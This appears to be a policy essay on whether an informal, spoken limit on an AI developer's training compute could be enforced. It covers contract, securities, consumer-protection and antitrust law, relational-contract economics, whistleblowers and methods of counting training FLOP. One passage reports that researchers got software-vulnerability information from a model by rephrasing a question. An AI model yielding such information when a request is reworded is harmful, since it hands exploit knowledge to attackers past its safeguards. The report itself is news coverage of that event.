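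To be effective, the telephone promise would have to cover experiments and later training as well as the final pre-training run. Verifying it would require access to the company's records of what its chips were doing, and probably a list of its data centres, including rented ones. To monitor it, someone would have to receive the figures regularly, so that the official did not have to wait for news of a suspicious lease. Enforcing it would require a penalty large enough to outweigh the value of an extra training run.

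The negotiator also says a government lawyer would strike the words "believe" and "should", which both appear in the White House accord, because nobody can prove a statement worded that way false. A company that never hires an auditor can still say it believes it should hire one. "We will not double our training compute" would be easier to prove false than the accord's wording, although its terms would still need to be defined.

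A confidential agreement of this kind can be binding. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had broken a 2018 agreement by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly. Companies accept these agreements because the president can block the investment. But CFIUS needs a foreign investment to review, so a developer that buys more chips with American money does not need its approval.

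Officials can also use a power that Congress created for another purpose. In June 2026 the government imposed an export control on Fable, an Anthropic model. Fortune (2026) described media reports that Amazon researchers had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question, and had told the White House. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. An official with that power could make it very expensive for a developer to ignore a request she made by phone. She would still have to justify the order on export grounds, and could not cite a broken promise about compute.

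States can turn a company's published rules into legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California could sue a developer that put a compute cap in its framework and exceeded it, though the penalty would be trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The law would not cover the telephone promise, which appears in no framework.

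### Promises the public has heard

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

The FTC has often used this power against companies that break privacy promises. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A first deception case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and the heavy penalties come if the company breaks the order. This process could be too slow to enforce a limit on a training run that lasts a few months.

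OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for superalignment would make a difficult deception case. The FTC would have to establish what the figure meant, then show that the promise was likely to influence customers. Probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of how much compute the safety team received. A business that chose a developer for its safety record might be a more convincing example, especially if the developer had used the promise in its sales material.

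The FTC has no deception case against a company over a secret understanding alone, because consumers never heard a claim that could mislead them. Silence can still be deceptive if it makes another company statement misleading. If the chief executive told customers that no government limit affected the company's capacity, the FTC might act on that statement. The case would be about the false denial, so the company could settle it by admitting the limit and still exceed it.

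### What a listed developer owes investors

A listed developer's duty to tell shareholders about a private limit depends first on whether the limit is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, for a total of about $81 billion, with trading due to start the next day.

A tight compute limit would almost certainly be material for Anthropic. By 30 September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to train competitive models without enough compute. It must make many of the payments however much capacity it uses, according to CNA's *Anthropic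 points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A cap could therefore leave Anthropic paying for chips it was not allowed to run.

Even a promise not to double yearly spending on computing could matter to investors. Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. To keep its 2026 spending below double the 2025 total, it would have had to spend less in the second half than in the first. A limit of ten times last year's spending might not be worth mentioning to investors.

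Companies do not have to disclose every material fact at once, so what they must disclose depends partly on when the official calls. If a company leaves a required material fact out of the registration statement it files before selling shares, buyers can sue over the omission itself. After listing, its quarterly and annual reports must describe known trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect results. It must also report material agreements outside the ordinary course of business, usually within four business days. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over silence under the main antifraud rule unless the silence made a statement misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, can still act if a company omits required information from its reports.

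Nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some of these warnings might mislead investors if an official had already obtained a limit by telephone. In one, quoted in Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic says that safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals "that do not adopt similar constraints", which would imply that it had chosen all its constraints. In another, quoted by CNA, it says that its positions on AI could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", which would imply that government action had yet to happen. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a claim of this second kind proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible data problems without disclosing that it had already found one.

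The SEC does not check each of these statements against the company's records. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice on its cover that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Developers have reason to be truthful mainly because they could face a lawsuit or an SEC investigation. These can lead to penalties or compensation for investors, but they do not make a developer keep to its limit, and it could still lawfully announce that it had decided to double its compute.

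Investors would also find it hard to challenge Anthropic's directors for agreeing to a limit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of responsible AI development and the interests of people its conduct affects. A single share held by its founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so shareholders who disliked a limit could sell their shares but probably could not vote it down.

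### Protection against threats

An official who gets so little help from the law may be tempted to rely on threats. The best-known American cases on informal coercion concern speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it told distributors in its notices that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done about the books. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though no one had banned a book.

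The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the case to continue. Officials may try to persuade companies and enforce the law against them, but may not use their power to coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone's views. But in 2025 an appeals court found that Vullo was immune from damages, so a company can prove that such a threat is unlawful and still receive no compensation.

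Neither case clearly protects a developer from an official who pressures it to buy fewer chips. The developer might argue that training a language model is expression, but a court could easily treat a compute cap as a rule about industrial equipment. The argument would be stronger if the official had threatened the developer over its public statements.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how uncertain even a speech claim can be. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could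 do "significant reputational harm" however it ended. A developer deciding whether to refuse a private request would have to consider that risk even if it expected to win.

Outside speech cases, companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally allows challenges only to final action, when the agency has finished making its decision and legal consequences follow. A telephone request probably does not qualify. If the official later denied the company a licence as punishment, the company could challenge the denial but would need evidence linking it to the call. The Freedom of Information Act would not help if neither person took notes, because it gives people access only to existing records.

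Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 covers "administrative guidance", meaning requests and recommendations that agencies make without using a binding power. Officials must tell the recipient the purpose and content of the guidance and who is responsible for it. If they give the guidance orally, the recipient can ask for these details in writing, and the officials must provide them unless this would cause exceptional administrative difficulty. They do not have to provide them if the guidance calls for action on the spot or repeats something they have already put in writing.

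Under Article 32 of the Japanese act, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company badly for refusing. Another provision bars them from pressuring a company by hinting at a licensing power they cannot or do not intend to use. When they give the same guidance to several companies, they generally have to publish its common terms. Under these rules, the chief executive could have found out on the day of the call whether the official wanted him not to double his compute or not to grow at all. He could also have found out what she was asking of his rivals.

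A document produced this way would not make the limit binding. Companies may also hesitate to ask for one, because the request could annoy an official they depend on. Retaliation is hard to prove when the official has a plausible reason for refusing a licence. The right to ask is still useful, because the document settles what the official said while both people remember the call.

### Several developers at once

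To address the chief executive's worry about rivals, the official could ask them all for the same limit. Anthropic apparently wants something similar. thezvi reads its October filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but thinks other pacing measures need to apply across the industry. But agreements between competitors to hold back may be illegal.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn some types of agreement automatically, or "per se", including agreements between competitors simply to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause on AI development could fall into this group because rivals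 would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products.

The law firm Holland & Knight applies the same analysis to limits on training compute, one of the measures Amodei suggested companies might coordinate. Developers buy compute rather than sell it, so they could argue that a cap does not restrict output. But if the cap means fewer or later models, customers have less to choose from. Chip makers and data-centre owners might also sue, because their largest customers would have agreed to buy less from them.

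Safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. Even so, developers would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has classed as a bare restriction on output.

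The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

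Felstead points out that the terms that would make a pause reliable, such as verification and penalties for leaving, would also help prove that an agreement existed. Keeping the limit unwritten does not avoid this problem, because the Sherman Act covers spoken agreements and courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave. A limit that companies agree on by telephone could therefore be too vague for them to enforce against each other but clear enough for a customer to challenge.

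An official's approval does not make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price and claimed that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court said they would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme. The official would do better to call each developer separately and let each decide alone. But if one developer would agree only if the others did, and she passed assurances between them, a court might find that they had made a single agreement through her.

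A federal promise not to prosecute would give only partial protection. Felstead notes that it would not bind state attorneys general, and customers could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research and in some cases limits damages to the actual loss, though Holland & Knight describe its protection as partial. The Act would suit a shared safety laboratory better than an agreement to stop training.

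The Defense Production Act offers companies stronger protection, because it gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved to help with national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Officials must attend the meetings and keep full transcripts, and the government publishes the agreement. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate companies that supplied medical equipment during the pandemic. Its use for a compute cap has not been tested, but it would require written records, which the telephone agreement lacks.

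Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at set levels of capability, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning would apply to a statutory cap on compute. Antitrust law generally lets developers lobby for such a law together, but they cannot safely adopt the cap among themselves before Congress passes it.

| Form of limit | Who can enforce it | What they must prove | Remedy |
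|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken promise by a developer to an official | The government, if there is a valid contract | Definite terms, something given in exchange and the official's actual authority | Money, or possibly an order to stop |
| Spoken promise by an official in return | The developer, if there is a valid contract | The same | Money, but rarely an order to perform |
| Public pledge | The FTC or a state attorney general | A misleading claim likely to affect customers' choices | An order, with penalties for breaking it |
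| Secret limit at a listed developer | Nobody can enforce the limit through securities law, but the SEC and investors can act on poor disclosure | A required material fact left out, or a misleading statement | Penalties or compensation |
| Signed agreement under a statute, as with CFIUS | The agency | A breach of the written terms | Fines or further conditions |
| Published order or statutory cap | The regulator, through the courts if necessary | A valid legal power and a breach | The penalties set by law |
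| Private agreement between developers | Probably nobody, if it breaks antitrust law. Governments and injured parties can challenge it | For a challenge, an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | An order ending the agreement, and triple damages for injured parties |

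## When an unwritten limit holds without a court

Companies keep many promises that no court would enforce. A supplier rushes an order because it wants the next one, and the customer pays extra because it may need another favour. Economists call such arrangements relational contracts, which Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) define in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. The telephone promise could hold for the same reason if the chief executive expects to need the official's goodwill again.

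Telser (1980) gives the basic rule in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. Each party decides for itself whether to continue the agreement, and stops only if it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain, in present value, by continuing.

### What the chief executive weighs

Suppose the developer and the official deal with each other every quarter. If the developer exceeds the limit, it makes a one-off gain, *g*, perhaps the profit from releasing a better model before a rival does. The official discovers the breach with probability *p*. If she does, the developer loses her goodwill, which is worth *v* in every later quarter. For example, she might choose another company for government work or refuse an export licence.

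A loss next year weighs less than a gain today. The developer therefore multiplies each future loss by a discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every quarter until the loss arrives. The losses add up to

*v* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Since the official discovers the breach only with probability *p*, the developer keeps its word if

*g* ≤ *p* × *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

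The same condition applies if the developer plans to exceed the limit every quarter until someone catches it, because it faces the same gamble each time.

Suppose the developer would gain $2 billion by breaking the limit, and the official's goodwill is worth $0.5 billion a quarter. With a discount factor of 0.95, all future goodwill is worth $9.5 billion today, so the developer complies if the chance of detection is at least 2/9.5, or about 21%. With a discount factor of 0.8, future goodwill is worth only $2 billion, the same as the gain, so the developer complies only if detection is certain.

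No ordinary interest rate would produce a quarterly discount factor of 0.8, but the developer also discounts the future because the relationship may end. A one-in-five chance each quarter that the official leaves her post, or that one company decisively wins the race, by itself lowers the factor to 0.8.

| Discount factor per quarter | Average length of the relationship, if its possible end is the only reason to discount | Value today of future goodwill | Lowest chance of detection that works |
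|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 quarters | $9.5 billion | 21% |
| 0.90 | 10 quarters | $4.5 billion | 44% |
| 0.80 | 5 quarters | $2 billion | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4 quarters | $1.5 billion | None |

An unwritten limit is less likely to hold when both sides know when their relationship will end than when the end date is uncertain. If both know that the official leaves in January and that her successor will ignore the promise, the developer has nothing to lose by breaking it in the final quarter. The official expects this, so she has little reason to reward the developer in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the day of the call. Cooperation rarely breaks down this completely in practice, because successors inherit some relationships, but an official in her last months should not expect much from a spoken promise.

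The official can also weaken the agreement by delivering her side of it too early. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, cites research on foreign investment that found deals tend to break down midway when one side receives its benefits at once and the other must wait. A five-year export licence granted on the day of the call would leave the chief executive with much less to lose than a licence the official renews every quarter.

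The developer also has reason for doubt, because it cannot tell how much the official values the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses this problem for an employer-like party that promises payment for effort and privately knows how well it could do elsewhere. If that party sets the terms, it wants to make its alternatives look poor, so that the other side expects to be paid and works hard, and then to break the promise. The official might likewise imply that the government depends on this developer while she is already talking to its rival.

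### Secret terms, visible conduct

If the chance of detection is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is zero however large the penalty. The official could threaten to cut the company off from every government contract, but she would never know when to do it. A developer that expects to gain from exceeding the limit would have no financial reason to respect it. It might still keep its word out of conscience. It might also stay under the limit because it never planned to grow that much, but then the promise has no effect.

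An unwritten limit can hold without publication, but the official needs some way to detect a breach. No one else has to find out, so she can rely on confidential figures as well as public ones. As Baker and colleagues explain, a court can enforce only terms that it can verify, whereas a relational contract can rest on outcomes that only the parties observe.

The parties must still observe something. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the customer cannot see how hard the supplier works but can see whether the goods are any good. The official is in a worse position because she does not see the developer's chips at work, and the finished model is a poor guide to how many chips the developer used, since better algorithms can produce the same improvement as more chips. She needs other evidence, such as reported figures or a data centre's electricity use.

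Some promises of this kind held during the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States privately told the Soviet Union that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey. Lipson thinks this was part of the bargain, although others argue that the missiles were due to be removed anyway. The promise was secret, but missile bases are hard to hide, so the Soviet Union could check whether the United States had kept it.

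SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a closer parallel because it capped quantities. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. In 1981 the State Department said the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan disliked SALT II, and said in 1982 that the parts the two sides were observing had to do with monitoring each other's weapons. Even so, the United States stayed within the treaty's overall limits until December 1986, a year after it would have expired. Unlike a telephone promise, the treaty had written terms. No court could enforce them, but each side could count many of the other's missiles and bombers by satellite.

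Publishing the terms achieves less if members can hide what they do. In 1983 the oil exporters' group OPEC announced a production ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day, but members often pumped more than their quotas. The enforcement section that OPEC's founders had planned had effectively disappeared by 1964.

Publishing a limit can still strengthen it. Customers, journalists and rivals who know the terms may notice a breach that the official misses. They may also stop trusting the company, which adds to the company's losses.

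### Disputes and false alarms

The official gains little from finding evidence of a breach if the developer can explain it away. Suppose she discovers half of all breaches, but in half of those cases the chief executive persuades her that "training compute" never included the experiments in question. His chance of being punished for a breach then falls from 50% to 25%, which is only just enough to deter him in the example with a discount factor of 0.95.

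Lipson describes a dispute of this kind between the American and Israeli intelligence services. The two countries had an understanding, backed by secret accords going back to 1951, not to run covert operations against each other, though both tolerated some spying. American officials considered running a paid agent inside the other country's government far more serious than ordinary intelligence-gathering, but the understanding left the boundary unclear. Lipson suggests that countries can clarify such limits over time by protesting and retaliating. An official could clarify a limit on AI developers the same way, but each clarification might come only after another training run.

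Verdier writes in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that the main risk of cooperating without binding commitments is that one side opportunistically stops and claims that circumstances have changed. An AI developer could usually make such a claim by pointing to a rival's new model or a surge of customers. Telser (2009) opens *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* with Machiavelli's remark that no prince has ever lacked legitimate grounds for breaking his word.

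A clear definition of training compute would prevent some of these quarrels, and an agreement can be clear without being legally enforceable. Baker and colleagues avoid calling relational contracts "implicit" because the word suggests vagueness, when the parties often need to understand their terms exactly. Writing the terms down privately would help even if the note had no legal force.

Honest mistakes are harder to remove. If the official monitors a data centre's electricity use, a popular new product could look like a secret training run, because both would raise it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same difficulty in a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a member cheats, but also when demand is weak. In their model, the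 firms choose a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they all produce at ordinary competitive levels for a fixed period before returning to restricted output.

No firm in this model cheats, because the risk of setting off a price war outweighs the gain. But price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway because cheating would become safe if they didn't respond to low prices.

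False alarms also make a compute limit harder to sustain. Suppose the official wrongly concludes in 5% of quarters that an honest developer has cheated, and permanently withdraws her goodwill. A developer that never broke its word would have a 64% chance of losing her goodwill within five years. Because honesty is then worth less to the developer, deterring a breach requires a higher chance of catching it. With the same gain, goodwill and discount factor of 0.95, that chance has to rise from 21% to about 46%.

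She could instead forgive the developer after a while, as the cartel does. But a one-year punishment would cost the developer less than $1.8 billion in the example, so it would not deter a $2 billion gain even if detection were certain. A two-year punishment would work if she caught at least 63% of breaches, leaving aside false alarms. Green and Porter find a similar trade-off for cartels, whose members do best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter. For the official, this would mean asking for a looser limit than she would like, so that the developer is less tempted to break it and she can punish less often.

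### An official who would rather not know

The condition also depends on the official acting on what she finds, and she has several reasons not to. By the time she learns of the breach, the training run may be over, and punishing the company will not undo it. Refusing an export licence could hurt an industry her government wants to support. She may also have told her superiors that the company was cooperating, or never told them about the limit at all.

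In Green and Porter's cartel, firms have an incentive to punish, because once the others raise their output, each firm earns most by raising its own. An official has no similar incentive. If nobody else can see the breach, she loses nothing by overlooking it, and the chief executive can work this out before he decides whether to breach the limit. If she discovers half of all breaches and acts on 40% of those, the chance of punishment is 20%, which is just too low to deter a breach in the example with a discount factor of 0.95.

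The AI Futures Project points out that a company could bribe the government to overlook how it spends its compute. The group expects such corruption to be easier to catch under a numerical limit than under a system that relies on experts' judgments of risk. This advantage disappears if only the company and the official it bribes know the number.

If a second person had access to the terms and the evidence, it would be riskier for the first to ignore a breach, and the terms would not have to be published. The Case Act of 1972 is a precedent from American foreign policy. It requires the executive to notify Congress of international agreements made without the Senate's consent. The executive can send sensitive agreements to the relevant committees in secret, and a later amendment requires officials to put oral agreements in writing. A similar rule for compute limits would let a committee ask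 whether the promise was kept. The limit would no longer be unwritten, but that would be a minor drawback.

### Rivals who have to take her word

A developer can respond to a rival's restraint only if it can see it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks none did because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify.

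If the official tells a rival that the first developer is holding back, the rival has reason to doubt her, because she would want it to believe this even if it were false. If the rival suspects that the first developer is secretly racing ahead, it will think it has more to gain from breaking its own promise. If that gain rises from $2 billion to $5 billion, the chance of detection must rise from 21% to 53% for the limit to hold, even with a discount factor of 0.95.

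The AI Futures Project compares voluntary pacing to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any one round but both do better over time if neither cheats. Companies could gradually slow down together if they all trusted the risk assessments. The group calls this very fragile, because one company breaking away could set them all racing again. A secret limit is even more fragile, because a rumour that one company had broken away could have the same effect, and nobody could disprove it.

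### What informality is good for

Despite these weaknesses, informal agreements are, according to Lipson, the most common form of international cooperation. He says governments use them because they avoid the delay, publicity and political obstacles of treaties and are easy to change afterwards. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, took eight years to complete, and SALT II took seven and then failed in the Senate. One of the Panama Canal treaties passed the Senate by a single vote, after heavy lobbying by President Carter and significant amendments.

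Speed matters even more with AI, because a developer can finish a training run in the time it takes a legislature to hold its first hearings. An official who fears that the next model will be dangerous may have to choose between calling the developer now and waiting for a statute that would come well after the model is trained. The call could be worth making even if it has only a modest chance of delaying the run.

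An informal limit is also easier to correct. Any definition of compute may go out of date, as happened when OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability from computation done at inference. Two people who agree on the purpose of a limit can adjust it quickly. Baker and colleagues note that relational contracts let the parties use detailed knowledge of their situation, including knowledge that would be too expensive to write into a contract in advance. They cite a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the car workers' union that still relied on informal understandings.

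Secrecy also has legitimate uses. A developer may tell an official how many chips it has and what it plans to train only if competitors will not find out. Koremenos (2014) quotes the legal scholar Cogan, who argues that informal agreements let governments adjust authority to differences in power that they cannot admit formally. Similarly, an official could privately ask only the company with the most advanced model to slow down. A published order would reveal which company was ahead and encourage the others to catch up.

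The evidence for these advantages consists mostly of cases and plausible reasoning. Koremenos reported knowing of no systematic test of Lipson's insights. The features that make informal agreements convenient also make them easy to abandon. As Lipson explains, a treaty is more credible because the country visibly stakes its reputation on it, while an informal promise is less visible and more ambiguous. Guzman, who also studies international agreements, observes that governments make their commitments less credible when they choose non-binding law or leave out monitoring. For compute, an informal limit seems most useful as a stopgap for a few months, when an official can already see roughly what the developer is doing.

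### Whether whistleblowers could replace auditors

An official without auditors might rely on the developer's own staff. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. The group would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

Under the compliance condition, if a breach brings a single fine and no other loss, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal the gain. For a $2 billion gain, a 21% chance of detection requires a fine of about $9.5 billion. A 5% chance requires $40 billion, eight times what Facebook agreed to pay for violating its privacy order. A 1% chance requires $200 billion, more than most companies could pay or most governments would try to collect.

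The outcome therefore depends on how likely somebody is to talk. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The official then has about a 10% chance of finding out if ten people know, and about 40% if fifty do. A big training run needs many engineers, so a developer would struggle to hide the run itself. But these chances are not independent, because colleagues share loyalties and often own shares that would lose value after a huge fine. A larger fine also gives the company a stronger reason to keep the facts to a small group.

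An engineer who knows about a training run may not know that it breaches the limit. She may see one job on one cluster but not the company's total, which perhaps only a few people in finance and infrastructure can add up. Under the telephone agreement, she has probably never heard of the limit either, so she could watch the company triple its training compute and see nothing to report. Interviews partly solve this problem, since an official can ask how many chips a run used without revealing why. But the company can refuse to let officials question its staff unless a law gives them that right.

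Whistleblower protections also depend on a law. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. Exceeding a limit that exists only in two people's memories probably wouldn't count as either a catastrophic danger or a violation.

Even when staff know about a promise, problems in keeping it may become public too late. People familiar with OpenAI's superalignment team revealed, without any audit, that it had trouble getting chips. But they did so only after the team had broken up, and they could not settle what the promised 20% meant.

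If backed by heavy fines and legal protection, whistleblowers could plausibly deter a large and obvious breach of a limit whose terms the staff know. They would be much less reliable against a developer that exceeded its limit by a tenth, or moved compute between uses that only a few people could tell apart. The fines, interviews and protections in the AI Futures Project's suggestion all require legislation, so the suggestion supports a binding limit without auditors but offers little support for a private promise made by telephone.

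## Counting compute and counting money

Suppose the company in the telephone example used 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training last year, so a promise not to double that sets the limit at 10^26. This year the company trains one new model. It uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the final pre-training run, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^25 on abandoned training runs, and 4 × 10^25 on generating training text with another of its models. If only the final pre-training run counts, the company has used 60% of its limit. If everything counts, it has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeded the limit by 50%.

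Both totals come from accurate records. An auditor could confirm every figure and still not know whether the company had kept its promise, because that depends on which work counts, over what period and for which companies.

### Estimating compute from the model or from the chips

Developers usually estimate a training run's compute instead of counting each operation. They can base the estimate on the size of the model and its training data, or on the chips used and how long they ran.

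To use the first method, a developer needs to know how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trained on. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces into which software divides text. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter. For a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this gives

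training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, compared this estimate with a more detailed calculation, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula's result was only about 6% too low, mainly because the formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts.

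Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Using the larger number would overstate its compute about 18-fold.

The second method uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

The peak rate is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform, which is close to 10^15 for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chip achieves. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1. If they ran at 40% utilisation for 67 days, or 5.8 million seconds, the total would be

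16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

the same as the first estimate. The utilisation and the number of days are illustrative. At 20% utilisation the same chips would do 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, and at 60% they would do 5.7 × 10^25, so a developer that reports only its chips and days leaves a threefold range.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute also describes a rougher version, which multiplies chip-days by the peak rate and leaves out utilisation. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests companies could use it for a first assessment. In the Llama example, it would give 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a 10^26 limit.

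Even careful estimates can disagree. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer might therefore calculate 8 × 10^25 FLOP from its model and 1.12 × 10^26 from its chips, the first below the limit and the second above it. The study proposes that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which would be about 9.5 × 10^25 here. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower, so a regulator following the study would have to choose between the two means.

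If a regulator wants only one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate. It is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. However, it may not show what the chips were doing. If two jobs share a chip, the usual measurements can't separate them, so a rule that counts only one of the jobs may require the developer to run them on separate hardware.

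### Counting operations of different sizes

A chip can typically perform twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, because capability depends mostly on the number of operations. Under this rule, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training could reach a FLOP limit in half the time on the same chips.

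The rule should also cover integer (whole-number) operations. The EU's AI Act counts floating-point operations, while California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations". A developer that trained a model largely with integer operations could argue that a limit written only in floating-point operations did not apply to most of the training.

Compute is also harder to count when models use very low-precision numbers. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that its compute might be as low as 0.16 × parameters × tokens, instead of 6 × parameters × tokens. But they derive this figure from the energy each operation uses, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to count all operations equally. With the lower figure, the company's pre-training run would count as 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25,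 even if the model was equally capable.

TPP, the measure in US export rules, avoids part of this problem by rating the chip instead of the job. It multiplies the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP.

In 8-bit mode the H100 performs twice as many operations at half the bit length, so its TPP is the same as in 16-bit mode. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* gives the same rating, 15,832, as an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The limit of 12 million TPP on rented compute therefore equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), which ChinaTalk rounds to 760.

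However, a developer that switched those chips from 16-bit to 8-bit training could do twice as many FLOP in a year without changing its TPP. TPP also doesn't measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. New designs that place memory beside the processors, or that hard-wire one type of model into the chip, may do much more useful work than other chips with the same TPP.

### Abandoned runs and repeated work

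The Frontier Model Forum leaves two kinds of computation out of its count. The first is recomputation, in which a developer that lacks the memory to store the many intermediate results of training a large model discards them and calculates them again later. The Forum argues that this saves memory without making the model more capable. The second is work on discarded versions of a model, which the Forum excludes because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them.

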